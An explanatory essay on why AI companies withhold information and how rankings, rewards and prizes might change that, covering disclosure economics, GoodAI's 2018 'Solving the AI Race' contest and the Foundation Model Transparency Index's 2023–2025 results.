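# Rankings, rewards and prizes for transparency at AI companies

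## Why AI companies withhold information and what could make them disclose it

Foundation models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are large AI models trained on broad data that people adapt to many uses. The European Union and California now legally require the companies that build them to publish some information, but much about training data, unreleased research and safety testing still becomes public only when a company chooses to release it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, training data or training method. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on 100 questions about openness, and the average was 37 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a revised set of questions. The average was about 41, with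 IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. Such a wide spread suggests that companies withhold information largely by choice.

Disclosure here means making information public, or giving it to a named outside party, when the company could have kept it private. This information is of three kinds. Data and methods cover what a company trained its model on, how much computation it used and how it built the system. Research milestones are the results and capabilities a company has reached, including those of unreleased models. Safety practices are the tests it runs, their results, its safeguards and the rules it sets itself for dangerous capabilities. The harm from disclosure differs among the three. A rival can copy a training method but gains little from learning that a competitor's safeguard failed a test. Rivals can learn from news of a milestone how far ahead or behind they are, and in some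 models of an AI race that knowledge makes the race worse.

### Four reasons for silence

Copyright is the clearest legal risk. A company that lists the books and websites in its training data gives their owners evidence for a lawsuit. In 2023 none of the ten companies earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its data. Anthropic later settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion, as Wan and colleagues note. Publishing safety records carries a similar risk, since a test that found a fault also shows that the company knew about it.

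The wish to protect trade secrets explains much of AI companies' silence about their methods and milestones. Google DeepMind used to publish widely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers, so that competitors would not profit from them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) repeats that account and includes the company's reply that it remained committed to publishing. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reports that companies across the industry are also publishing less, and that ideas now pass more slowly between them as a result.

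Companies also cite security, arguing that disclosing details could endanger society. This is a strong reason to withhold instructions that would help someone defeat a safeguard, but a weak one for withholding data labelers' wages or how a user harmed by a model can seek redress. When publication would be dangerous, a company can often still show the material to a trusted inspector.

Companies may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, which summarises the Financial Times report, researchers said that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. They said that it also held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain by embarrassment. Some information probably goes undisclosed because companies put little effort into reporting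 it. Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, and attributed much of the difference to effort.

An outsider who meets a refusal cannot tell which reason lies behind it. Economists have an argument that this should not matter much.

### Why silence should collapse

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a merchant selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The merchant may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box holds "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Buyers expect the worst quality consistent with what they hear, so the merchant does best by telling the whole truth, even if he has no competitors. Economists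 call this process "unraveling". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot falsify them.

For example, five companies have models of quality 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each company knows its own figure, but buyers know only the five figures, not which company each belongs to. Buyers pay what they believe a model is worth, so if a company doesn't disclose its figure, they pay it the average for all the companies they think are silent. The table shows the best company in the silent group at each step.

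| Companies still silent | Price of a silent company's model | Best one's return if disclosure is free | Best one's return if disclosure costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 90 | 75 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | −5 |

When disclosure is free, the best of the companies withholding information always earns more by disclosing it, because outsiders judge silent companies by their average. Once it discloses, that average falls, so the next best company then gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst company is left, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

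If disclosure costs 15, the process stops at the fourth row. The company of quality 30 would keep 15 after paying to disclose, but it earns 20 by staying silent with the company of quality 10. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, even though they have reasoned correctly. In general, when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. In their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) trace this rule to work from around 1980.

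Legal exposure, lost secrets and security risks are costs of disclosure, like the 15 in this arithmetic. Embarrassment corresponds to low quality instead. Silence should not protect a company whose only reason for it is embarrassment, because buyers would already have assumed the worst.

### Which assumptions AI markets break

The argument works only if outsiders can check what a company tells them. Grossman limited it to claims that a third party can verify at almost no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. "We tested the model thoroughly and found it safe" is closer to the doctor's claim. If nobody can check the figures in the example, the company of quality 10 can claim 90 as easily as the company whose quality is 90, so every model sells for 50.

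Checking each claim is not enough either. Milgrom pointed out that his result also assumes that buyers can detect concealment, in effect verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". He then showed that when buyers can absorb only a few of the facts a salesman holds, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, a company could pick favourable tests for a system card, the document in which it reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, even if every number in it is true.

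When some companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, bad companies can also stay silent more easily. Suppose that disclosure is free for every company except the one of quality 90, which has a method too valuable to reveal, and that buyers know this. The companies of quality 70 and 50 still disclose. The company of quality 30 does not, because buyers judge silent companies by their average quality, which is now 43 for the group of 10, 30 and 90. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models all such frictions as a cost that only the company can observe, and finds that uncertainty about the cost, as well as its size, changes what companies disclose. Under some conditions, companies even publish bad news.

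Buyers must also care about the hidden quality and notice when a company withholds it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that players with private information in laboratory games revealed good news and withheld bad, and that many of the players facing them were not sceptical enough of silence. If half the buyers in the example make this mistake and treat any silent company as average, worth 50, and the price settles midway between the two groups' valuations, the two worst companies earn 35 each by staying silent. The company of quality 30 then has no reason to disclose, even when disclosure is free.

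*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on buyers of AI. In its simulated market, participants could, over ten rounds, hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any disclosure, people used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. When the experimenters disclosed each system's accuracy but not the quality of its data, participants avoided poor systems at high rates, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. Even when both figures were disclosed, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. These results suggest that buyers use simple, true information about quality that affects them. But the experimenters guaranteed that the labels were true, and participants bore the consequences of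 a bad choice themselves. Much safety information meets neither condition. A firm buying a coding assistant wants working code, and may pay nothing extra for evidence that the model would refuse to help someone else build a weapon.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a company may also find it cheaper to look trustworthy than to prove it. Hotz and Xiao show that even a high-quality seller may prefer not to disclose, because fuller information can intensify price competition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that good sellers may also stay silent when they cannot predict their audience's tastes, and cites a study in which top business schools were the least likely to publicise their rankings. AI companies face such an audience, since a list of training sources that pleases researchers may anger novelists.

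### Rankings, rewards and prizes

If the market does not push companies to disclose information, others can try to change their incentives. With a ranking, outsiders score companies on a fixed set of questions and publish the results. They do some of the checking that buyers cannot do, and they publicly give a company zero for information it does not disclose. A ranking pays the company nothing, so it works only if someone the company depends on reacts to the score.

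A reward attaches a legal or commercial benefit to disclosure, such as protection from a penalty or access to a contract. In the example with a cost of 15, any reward above 5 leads the company of quality 30 to disclose. The companies of quality 50, 70 and 90 also receive the reward, although they would have disclosed anyway, so four rewards produce only one new disclosure. A prize is money promised in advance to whoever meets a stated goal, such as publishing a method that others can reuse. Outsiders can usually enter too, which makes prizes useful for producing open knowledge. But the most likely winner has little to lose by publishing, so it is seldom the company with the most to hide.

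Rankings depend on their audience to influence companies. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) expect their ranking to help the media, policymakers, investors, customers and the public put pressure on companies, and to strengthen employees who argue for openness. Of these groups, policymakers, investors, customers and employees can influence a company directly.

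Customers can press AI companies for information by refusing to buy without it. Businesses that build products on a model have the most leverage because they can ask for information while negotiating a contract. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers' demands may help explain their scores, but these companies may also differ from the others in other ways.

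Investors can press a company to disclose information by raising its cost of capital. They want to know about hidden liabilities, but they may not want the company to reveal them to potential plaintiffs.

Skilled researchers are scarce and can leave, which could push companies to let them publish more. In 2022–23 Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires that the data firm Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, Nolan reported in August 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, but current and former staff also blamed rival pay offers, low morale and the chance to get shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, all in the same middle group as Google in the 2025 index, which further weakens the case that they left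 over the rules. Freedom to publish may matter to researchers, but these figures can't separate its effect from that of money.

Regulators and legislators can require disclosure by law instead of trying to persuade companies. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments over a late safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Unlike a statute, such a letter cannot compel a company to disclose anything. By Wan and colleagues' own account, the 2023 index influenced the transparency rules in one such statute, the EU's AI Act.

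### Five tests of effect

Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to attribute changes in corporate behaviour to a particular cause, because companies seldom say why they change and several pressures usually act at once. Five questions narrow down the possible causes.

To judge whether an incentive increased disclosure, researchers need a baseline measured in the same way before the incentive began. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but the researchers searched for public information themselves in the first year and asked companies to submit it in the second. A company could therefore gain points for a fact that the first search had missed. To account for this, the researchers counted newly public information separately, and found it on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions per company.

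A company that publishes a safety report a month after getting a bad grade may be responding to the grade, or it may have been preparing the report for a legal deadline. Timing can more easily rule out an incentive as the cause of a disclosure than prove that it was the cause.

Comparing companies that faced an incentive with similar companies that did not helps show whether the incentive caused a change. Bommasani and colleagues take as a model a 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini, which made this comparison for face recognition. An earlier audit had found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, those three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably, while systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had gaps about as large as the original three had shown. General progress in the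 technology would have helped all five companies, so it probably does not explain the difference. But the companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so some other difference between them could account for part of the result.

Companies can publish a lot of information that nobody can use, which critics call transparency-washing, and any fixed list of questions gives them a reason to write for the score. Wan and colleagues found that companies report many evaluations of their models but often describe the method in too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

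AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained among the three most open companies in the index. When a company stops publishing a figure, that is stronger evidence that the index's effect on disclosure wore off than a lower total score, which can be misleading because the index changed its questions in 2025.

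## GoodAI's 2018 prize contest on avoiding an AI race

In 2018 the Prague company GoodAI offered $15,000 in prizes for ways to keep competition in AI from eroding safety. Marek Rosa, a video-game developer, had started GoodAI in 2014 with his own money. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, so GoodAI was itself a small competitor in the AI race.

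The contest was the second round of the General AI Challenge, a planned series for which GoodAI set aside $5 million. In the first round, in 2017, entrants programmed software agents that exchanged messages with a test environment, and the organisers measured how efficiently each agent used old skills to learn new ones. Rosa (2017) counted more than 500 registrations from 56 countries, but only 13 submissions for the main prize. The jury chose no winner and split the second prize of $7,000 among four finalists, according to GoodAI's *Round results*.

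### From the Prague workshop to the contest

Work on the second round began on 29 May 2017 with a small workshop at GoodAI's office. The participants feared that the first company to build AGI would gain a lead no rival could close, and that this prospect would tempt every company to cut safety work to get there first. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) concluded that discussing the problem might not be enough and that companies would need stronger incentives to cooperate.

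They suggested that alliances between companies should admit newcomers, who could start by cooperating on matters of little commercial importance. They also suggested that safety research should be open, and that anyone should be able to use it for free and anonymously through a kind of "AI safety helpline". A company that asks outside experts about a safety problem may reveal what it is building and where it is stuck, and anonymity would prevent that. But the public would not learn which companies had problems or whether they fixed them.

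GoodAI planned to judge the entries in two stages. In the first, "expert acceptance", a jury would reward the most promising idea for preventing the rushed release of unsafe AGI. In the second, "business acceptance", industry leaders would assess the jury's ten best entries, and perhaps a few others they chose, for a separate prize. An executive's praise for an essay would not have committed a company to anything, but this stage would at least have shown which ideas companies found tolerable.

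At a second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, some participants thought that competition could be useful, and the organisers began to speak of managing a race instead of avoiding one. The workshop also led them to postpone the launch from late 2017 to January 2018 so that more partners and members of the public could help design the round. The participants came from universities, research centres, a magazine and smaller companies, but none were from Google, Facebook or OpenAI.

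Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the Tokyo discussion, favoured seeking solutions in public mainly because openness builds trust and the outcome affects everyone. They also argued that organisations which are open about their goals and consistent in their actions have a better chance of forming lasting alliances. They left contestants to work out how much transparency is best, how anyone could demonstrate it, and how openly to publish solutions to the race.

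### How the judges chose

The round ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018. Entrants could submit policies, frameworks for analysis, roadmaps or better ways of posing the problem. Each entry needed a summary of at most two pages and could include a longer text. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* records 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. GoodAI's staff read all the submissions and gave the judges an anonymised shortlist. Rosa, who was one of the judges, writes in *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018) that they scored the entries independently and then met to count the scores.

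The judges gave each entry 0 to 3 points on each of five criteria:

- Impact: how far the idea could improve humanity's chances of a good future.
- Feasibility: how practical it would be to carry out.
- Acceptance: how likely the people and organisations involved were to agree to it.
- Integrity: how ethical it was, including whether it put anyone at a disadvantage.
- Novelty: whether anyone had suggested it before.

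GoodAI's accounts of the results do not mention an assessment by industry leaders. The closest measure of "business acceptance" was the acceptance score, the judges' own guess about how others would react. If all five criteria counted equally, an entry could earn 12 of the 15 points even if the judges thought no company would accept it. However, the contest's advisory board included Tencent's chief European representative, according to Singularity Weblog's *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*.

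In the first round, the organisers could run an agent and see how well it learned, but they had no such test for a proposal to make a future race safer. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution, but GoodAI still awarded prizes to the six highest-scoring entries. *Solving the AI Race Finalists* (Worley, 2018) lists the awards.

| Award | Winner | Background | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
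| $3,000 | Kesavan Athimoolam | Freelancer working on AGI | *Solving the Artificial Intelligence Race* |
| $3,000 | Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | Writer on global risks; engineering professor | *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* |
| $3,000 | Ehrik Aldana | Research fellow at a law school | *A Theory of International AI Coordination* |
| $2,000 | David Klimek | Business consultant | *Framework for managing risks related to emergence of AI/AGI* |
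| $2,000 | Gordon Worley | AI safety researcher | *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* |
| $2,000 | Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | Screenwriter and novelist; writing student | *The AI Engineers' Guild* |

GoodAI had hoped to attract people from outside the small community of AI safety researchers, and about half the awards went to such people. Turchin, Denkenberger, Aldana and Worley had all worked on AI risk or at institutes that study such risks. GoodAI's biographies do not mention any winner working at a company that builds large AI models.

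### What the winners proposed

GoodAI listed Athimoolam's entry first. According to GoodAI's biography of him, he was working on "safe and inspectable" AGI inspired by biology and doubted that deep learning would lead to AGI. GoodAI put the winning entries online but did not summarise his proposals, and web searches do not turn up the text of his entry. It is unclear from the title and biography whether he wanted to reward companies for sharing data and milestones, rank them by privacy and inspectability, or hold open contests for safe designs. None of these ideas appears in the titles of the entries by Aldana, by Klimek, or by Stuttard and Slabukho either. After the awards, Worley, and separately Turchin and Denkenberger, published papers on the subjects of their entries.

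*Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (Worley, October 2018) proposes a self-regulatory organisation, a voluntary body through which an industry polices itself. The paper has not been peer reviewed and may differ from the prize entry. The central idea is probably the same, since Worley posted a nearly identical summary, *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation*, in March 2018, while the contest was open.

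Worley explains the problem with an example. Two companies each spend $1 trillion on building AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If one finishes first, it takes the whole market and makes $3 trillion in profit, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they finish together, they split the market and make $1 trillion each. They could agree to finish together and spend more time on safety, but either could pretend to cooperate and race in secret. The table shows company A's profit in trillions of dollars. Its last row adds a $2.5 trillion penalty for racing.

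| Company A's choice | If company B races | If company B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | 1 |
| Race | 1 | 3 |
| Race and pay the penalty | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, racing earns company A $2 trillion more than cooperating, whatever company B does. The same is true for company B, so both race. A penalty above $2 trillion would make cooperating more profitable for both, and Worley expects the organisation to need several kinds of pressure to reach that level. It could inspect companies to show each that the other was cooperating, impose fines agreed by contract, criticise companies publicly, have them share discoveries, and require them to shut down any AGI built outside the agreement.

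Most of these penalties depend on inspection, because the organisation can punish only the companies it catches racing in secret. Worley's figure of $2 trillion assumes that it catches all of them. If inspectors caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed $4 trillion, the value of the entire market. Better access to companies' records would therefore allow much smaller penalties.

The example also shows why companies might not join. Each earns $1 trillion whether both race or both cooperate, and the harm from unsafe AGI falls largely on everyone else, so neither has a financial reason to create a body that could fine it. Worley's examples from other industries suggest that the threat of regulation could provide one. Advertisers regulate themselves partly to avoid stricter government rules, and Worley credits the privacy certifier TrustArc with keeping online privacy lightly regulated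 in most countries outside the EU. Companies might join an AI body for the same reason, but the body could then weaken the case for laws that would force them to disclose more.

Worley also suggests that the organisation could certify companies' safety work. One model is LEED, which certifies environmentally friendly buildings at several levels. This is the closest the paper comes to a ranking. A certificate would reward companies for showing their work to an inspector, though not necessarily for publishing it.

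Worley concedes that such a body could make companies appear to be doing more than they were, reward the wrong behaviour, divert money from technical research or become a "guild" that shuts out qualified researchers. The last objection may apply to Stuttard and Slabukho's proposal, whose title suggests a body of individual engineers. Worley cites professional associations of doctors, lawyers and engineers that act as unofficial regulators in the United States. An engineers' guild could perhaps protect members who refused unsafe work, but the title alone does not show whether Stuttard and Slabukho intended this.

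*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) contains the proposal closest to a reward for sharing data and milestones. The article is probably a later version of Turchin and Denkenberger's entry, because it covers the same subject and appeared in the journal to which one of the judges, Roman Yampolskiy, had invited contestants to submit their work.

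One of the article's many ideas is an "open net" of AI teams that freely exchange ideas, datasets and results. Each member has access to the others' work, so no member can easily pull far ahead, and outsiders tend to fall behind. Members would also notice when someone stopped sharing. Turchin and colleagues give the example of German scientists who stopped publishing on uranium in 1939, which hinted that they were working on a bomb. Grossman's argument about the apple merchant also relies on the idea that people can infer something from silence when disclosure is normal.

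The scheme's weakness is that a company could use the shared results without contributing its own. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the members' advantage depends on how much of their work becomes public. Outsiders benefit without joining if members publish everything, while companies have more reason to join if members share only with one another, but then the public learns little. The scheme is therefore better suited to getting companies to disclose to their rivals than to the public.

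Even disclosure to rivals could do harm. The article cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that openness could speed up dangerous research. It also cites a model in which the risk is lower when teams know neither their own capabilities nor those of others. On that view, it may be wise to share safety methods but not to announce milestones.

Turchin and colleagues also consider a compulsory version, a United Nations agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. It would demand openness and carry out inspections, and in return give each member access to the others' recent results. They think it would need the power to use force and would get little support unless a spectacular AI accident happened first.

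The article also cites a warning about financial rewards from Seth Baum, who studies how to promote beneficial AI. He noted that payment can reduce people's own motivation to do the right thing, so that they lose interest when the money stops. This could apply to companies rewarded for disclosure, but the article gives no evidence from AI companies.

Neither Worley's paper nor this article proposes a public ranking of AI companies or an open contest for safe designs. Turchin and colleagues leave the open net out of the approaches they finally favour, but they include selling AI safety as a service, a commercial offering similar to the Prague workshop's helpline. They argue that a product with customer support would reach more companies than a published document.

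### What came of the contest

Five of the prize winners attended a conference in Prague in August 2018, where their panel also included people from Nvidia, the United Nations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Ideas from the contest appeared in the two later papers, but Turchin, Denkenberger and Worley were already working on AI risk and might have written something similar without the prize.

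When Rosa announced the winners, he wrote that the next round would probably use concrete performance measures and test how robust the solutions were, which the second round had not done. GoodAI's list of results contains only two rounds, so the third probably never took place.

In March 2018, *Solving the AI Race* (Afanasjeva, 2018) still described the fund as $5 million in prizes "over the following years". The two listed rounds paid out $22,000, about 0.4% of that. GoodAI does not report that any AI company adopted one of the winning ideas. The contest gave companies little reason to adopt them, because the money went to the winning entrants, and a company that opened its records or accepted inspections would have earned nothing.

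## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on AI companies themselves, whereas GoodAI paid outsiders for ideas about how those companies should behave. A Stanford-led team of researchers scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it has made public, and publishes the results as a ranking. When the index launched in October 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, hoped that a clear comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

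Further editions followed in May 2024 and December 2025. Wan and colleagues published their paper on the December 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, but there seems to be no 2026 edition yet. In July 2026, Bommasani and colleagues' results page still showed the December 2025 scores, and a web search found nothing newer.

### How the researchers score a company

Each of the 100 questions, or indicators, is worth one point. In 2025, 34 covered the data, labour, computing power and money that went into building a model. Another 30 covered the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 covered what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

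The researchers then choose companies, looking for prominent models and a mix of countries and types of business. They invited 19 companies in 2024 and 23 in 2025. They judge each company on one flagship model. Companies that take part choose their own, so they could put forward their most transparent model instead of their most important one. Bommasani and colleagues conceded in 2024 that they could not rule this out.

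The researchers have changed how they gather evidence with each edition. They searched for it themselves in 2023, used reports from the companies in 2024, and combined the two methods in 2025. That year, seven companies wrote reports answering all 100 questions, and the researchers compiled reports for six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For those six, they also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that searched the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on eight. The researchers checked the agent's findings and decided every score. They had no second search in 2023, so that year's scores were probably somewhat too low.

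Two researchers score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89% of 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then receives its draft scores and can object, correct its answers or add information. In 2023 eight of the ten companies contested some of their scores. In 2025 each company changed or clarified an average of 18.9 answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points, about a quarter of the final average.

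The question about hardware shows how exact an answer has to be. To earn the point, a company must give both the type and the amount of the main hardware it used to build its model. In 2024 Meta reported 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2. In 2025 it reported that Llama 4 used a newer chip, the H100, for a total of 7.38 million hours of chip time, but it didn't give the number of chips. Meta did not earn the point, because that total would fit 10,000 chips running for a month or 1,000 running for ten months. AI21 Labs gave only rough figures that year, about 1,500 processors, some 60% of them from Nvidia and 40% from Google, but it earned the point because they covered both type and amount.

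A company can lose a point over a single missing detail. OpenAI earned the point for its policy on keeping and deleting users' data, but Anthropic did not, because it left unclear how a deletion request would affect the training data of its current and future models.

### What the three editions found

In 2023 the scores of the ten companies ranged from 12 for Amazon to 54 for Meta, with a mean of 37. Yet for 82 of the 100 questions, at least one company had published a sufficient answer. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies could become much more open by copying what their competitors already did.

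The mean score rose to 58 in 2024, when the researchers scored 14 companies. Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which built their model in an open collaboration called BigCode, scored highest, with 85. Companies answered 51% of the questions on computing power, up from 17%. The figure for questions about the people who label and write training data rose from 17% to 50%, partly because three companies said they used no outside workers. The other 11 averaged 36%.

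In 2025 the mean score was 41, and scores varied more widely than in any previous year. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its model. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of those 34 points. Companies disclosed the most about their rules for users and their advice to businesses building on their models, and the least about their training data and how people use their models.

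IBM and Writer were the only companies to publish what their models had cost. IBM estimated $10 million, including $4 million spent on processing data, and Writer estimated between $7 million and $8 million. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Wan and colleagues point out that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. The companies at the top of the ranking may disclose more because they have fewer valuable secrets to protect.

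The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
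| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

Four companies were new to the index in 2025: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, scored 11 points higher on average than those that had not. The signatories include xAI, which signed only part of the Code. The Code is very unlikely to have caused the difference, because it came out while the scoring was under way. Without IBM, the signatories' lead shrinks to about four points.

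### How much of the 2025 decline is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition of the index. The mean score had fallen by 17 points, but the companies in the ranking had also changed. Readers can use the published scores to separate the effect of that change from changes in individual companies' scores.

| Group of companies | Mean score |
|---|---|
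| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine that stayed, at their 2024 scores | 55.3 |
| The same nine, at their 2025 scores | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025, with the four newcomers | 40.7 |

The average score fell by 17 points, and about 11 of those points came from changes in which companies were ranked. The five companies that left had averaged about 63, and the four that joined averaged about 22. The scores of the nine companies that stayed fell by six points on average.

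Part of that remaining fall comes from harder questions. In 2025 the researchers introduced 55 new questions, altered 36 and kept nine unchanged. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. It also had to publish the code and prompts for a test to show that outsiders could repeat it. A few questions became easier. Companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they could earn a point by naming a supplier that held the requested information.

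Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers gathered the information themselves and probably found less than the companies would have supplied. The other seven companies wrote reports in both years. Their mean score fell only from 56 to 54, but individual scores changed much more, with large gains for IBM and Writer and large drops for Meta and OpenAI.

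The most reliable test would compare the same companies on the nine unchanged questions. Wan and colleagues did this, but they report examples instead of a score. The size of the real decline is therefore unclear, though the examples leave little doubt that some companies became more secretive.

### What companies stopped publishing

AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its figures for computing power, energy and emissions, as well as the size of its training data, which it had put at 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 2024. It now referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes for the environmental effects of training. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. It had also explained how it enforced its rules for GPT-4, using automated filters, human reviewers, warnings and bans. Its system card for o3, the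 model scored in 2025, has much less on enforcement.

Meta's disclosures shrank the most among the large companies. Its long technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of behaviour Meta tried to prevent, such as helping with crimes or giving unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no such list elsewhere. It still released a model card, which included an estimate of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide from training. Of the 29 points Meta lost, 13 came from questions about the model itself.

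Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which drew the British lawmakers' letter. The index gives a company the point for risk testing only if it tests before release and publishes the results at release. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point in 2025, and Google did not. By contrast, every company except Midjourney published tests of its model's abilities. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the companies' interests, since good results on ability help to sell a model, while results on risk may help someone sue its maker.

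Companies now say more often that they are withholding information. Amazon did so for 33 of the 100 questions and Google for 30, while Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. Google gave the fullest reasons, arguing that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data, and that figures for computing power could help competitors and criminals work out how it builds its models. Yet both Google and Anthropic described how they protect their models from theft, even though secrecy on that subject would seem the easiest to defend on security grounds. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that companies can answer in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

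### Did the index cause the gains of 2024?

In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the index "likely contributes" to greater openness. Their best evidence is the information that companies published for the first time during the scoring. On average, each company published new information on 16.6 questions but gained only 14.2 points, because some of the new answers fell short of the standard. Without those points the mean would have been about 44, seven points above the 2023 figure. That remaining increase could reflect the different mix of companies, documents published between the two editions, or documents that the researchers missed in their first search.

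The index probably prompted some of these disclosures, since their timing is hard to explain otherwise. For example, Writer revealed that it had trained its model for 74 days on 1,024 chips, and AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, a model it had already released. Customers may also have influenced the disclosures, since some companies told the researchers that they took part because customers wanted to know more about their products.

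Three companies each submitted the same model in 2023 and 2024, so a new and better-documented product cannot explain their gains. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate. The index may have led AI21 Labs, a small company eager to look open, to disclose much more, but it hardly changed what OpenAI, the best-known company in the industry, disclosed.

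Bommasani and colleagues also compared the eight companies that had been in the 2023 ranking with the six that had not, much as Raji and Buolamwini had done for face recognition. A few months after that ranking, the eight averaged 58 and the newcomers averaged 57.5. The eight should have been well ahead if a poor public score shames companies into disclosing more. The comparison is imperfect, because three of the six newcomers let anyone download their models, against three of the other eight, and such companies tend to score higher. The newcomers could also read the questions in advance. Still, the result suggests that directly asking companies for a report, then discussing it with them for weeks, drew out more information than the earlier ranking did.

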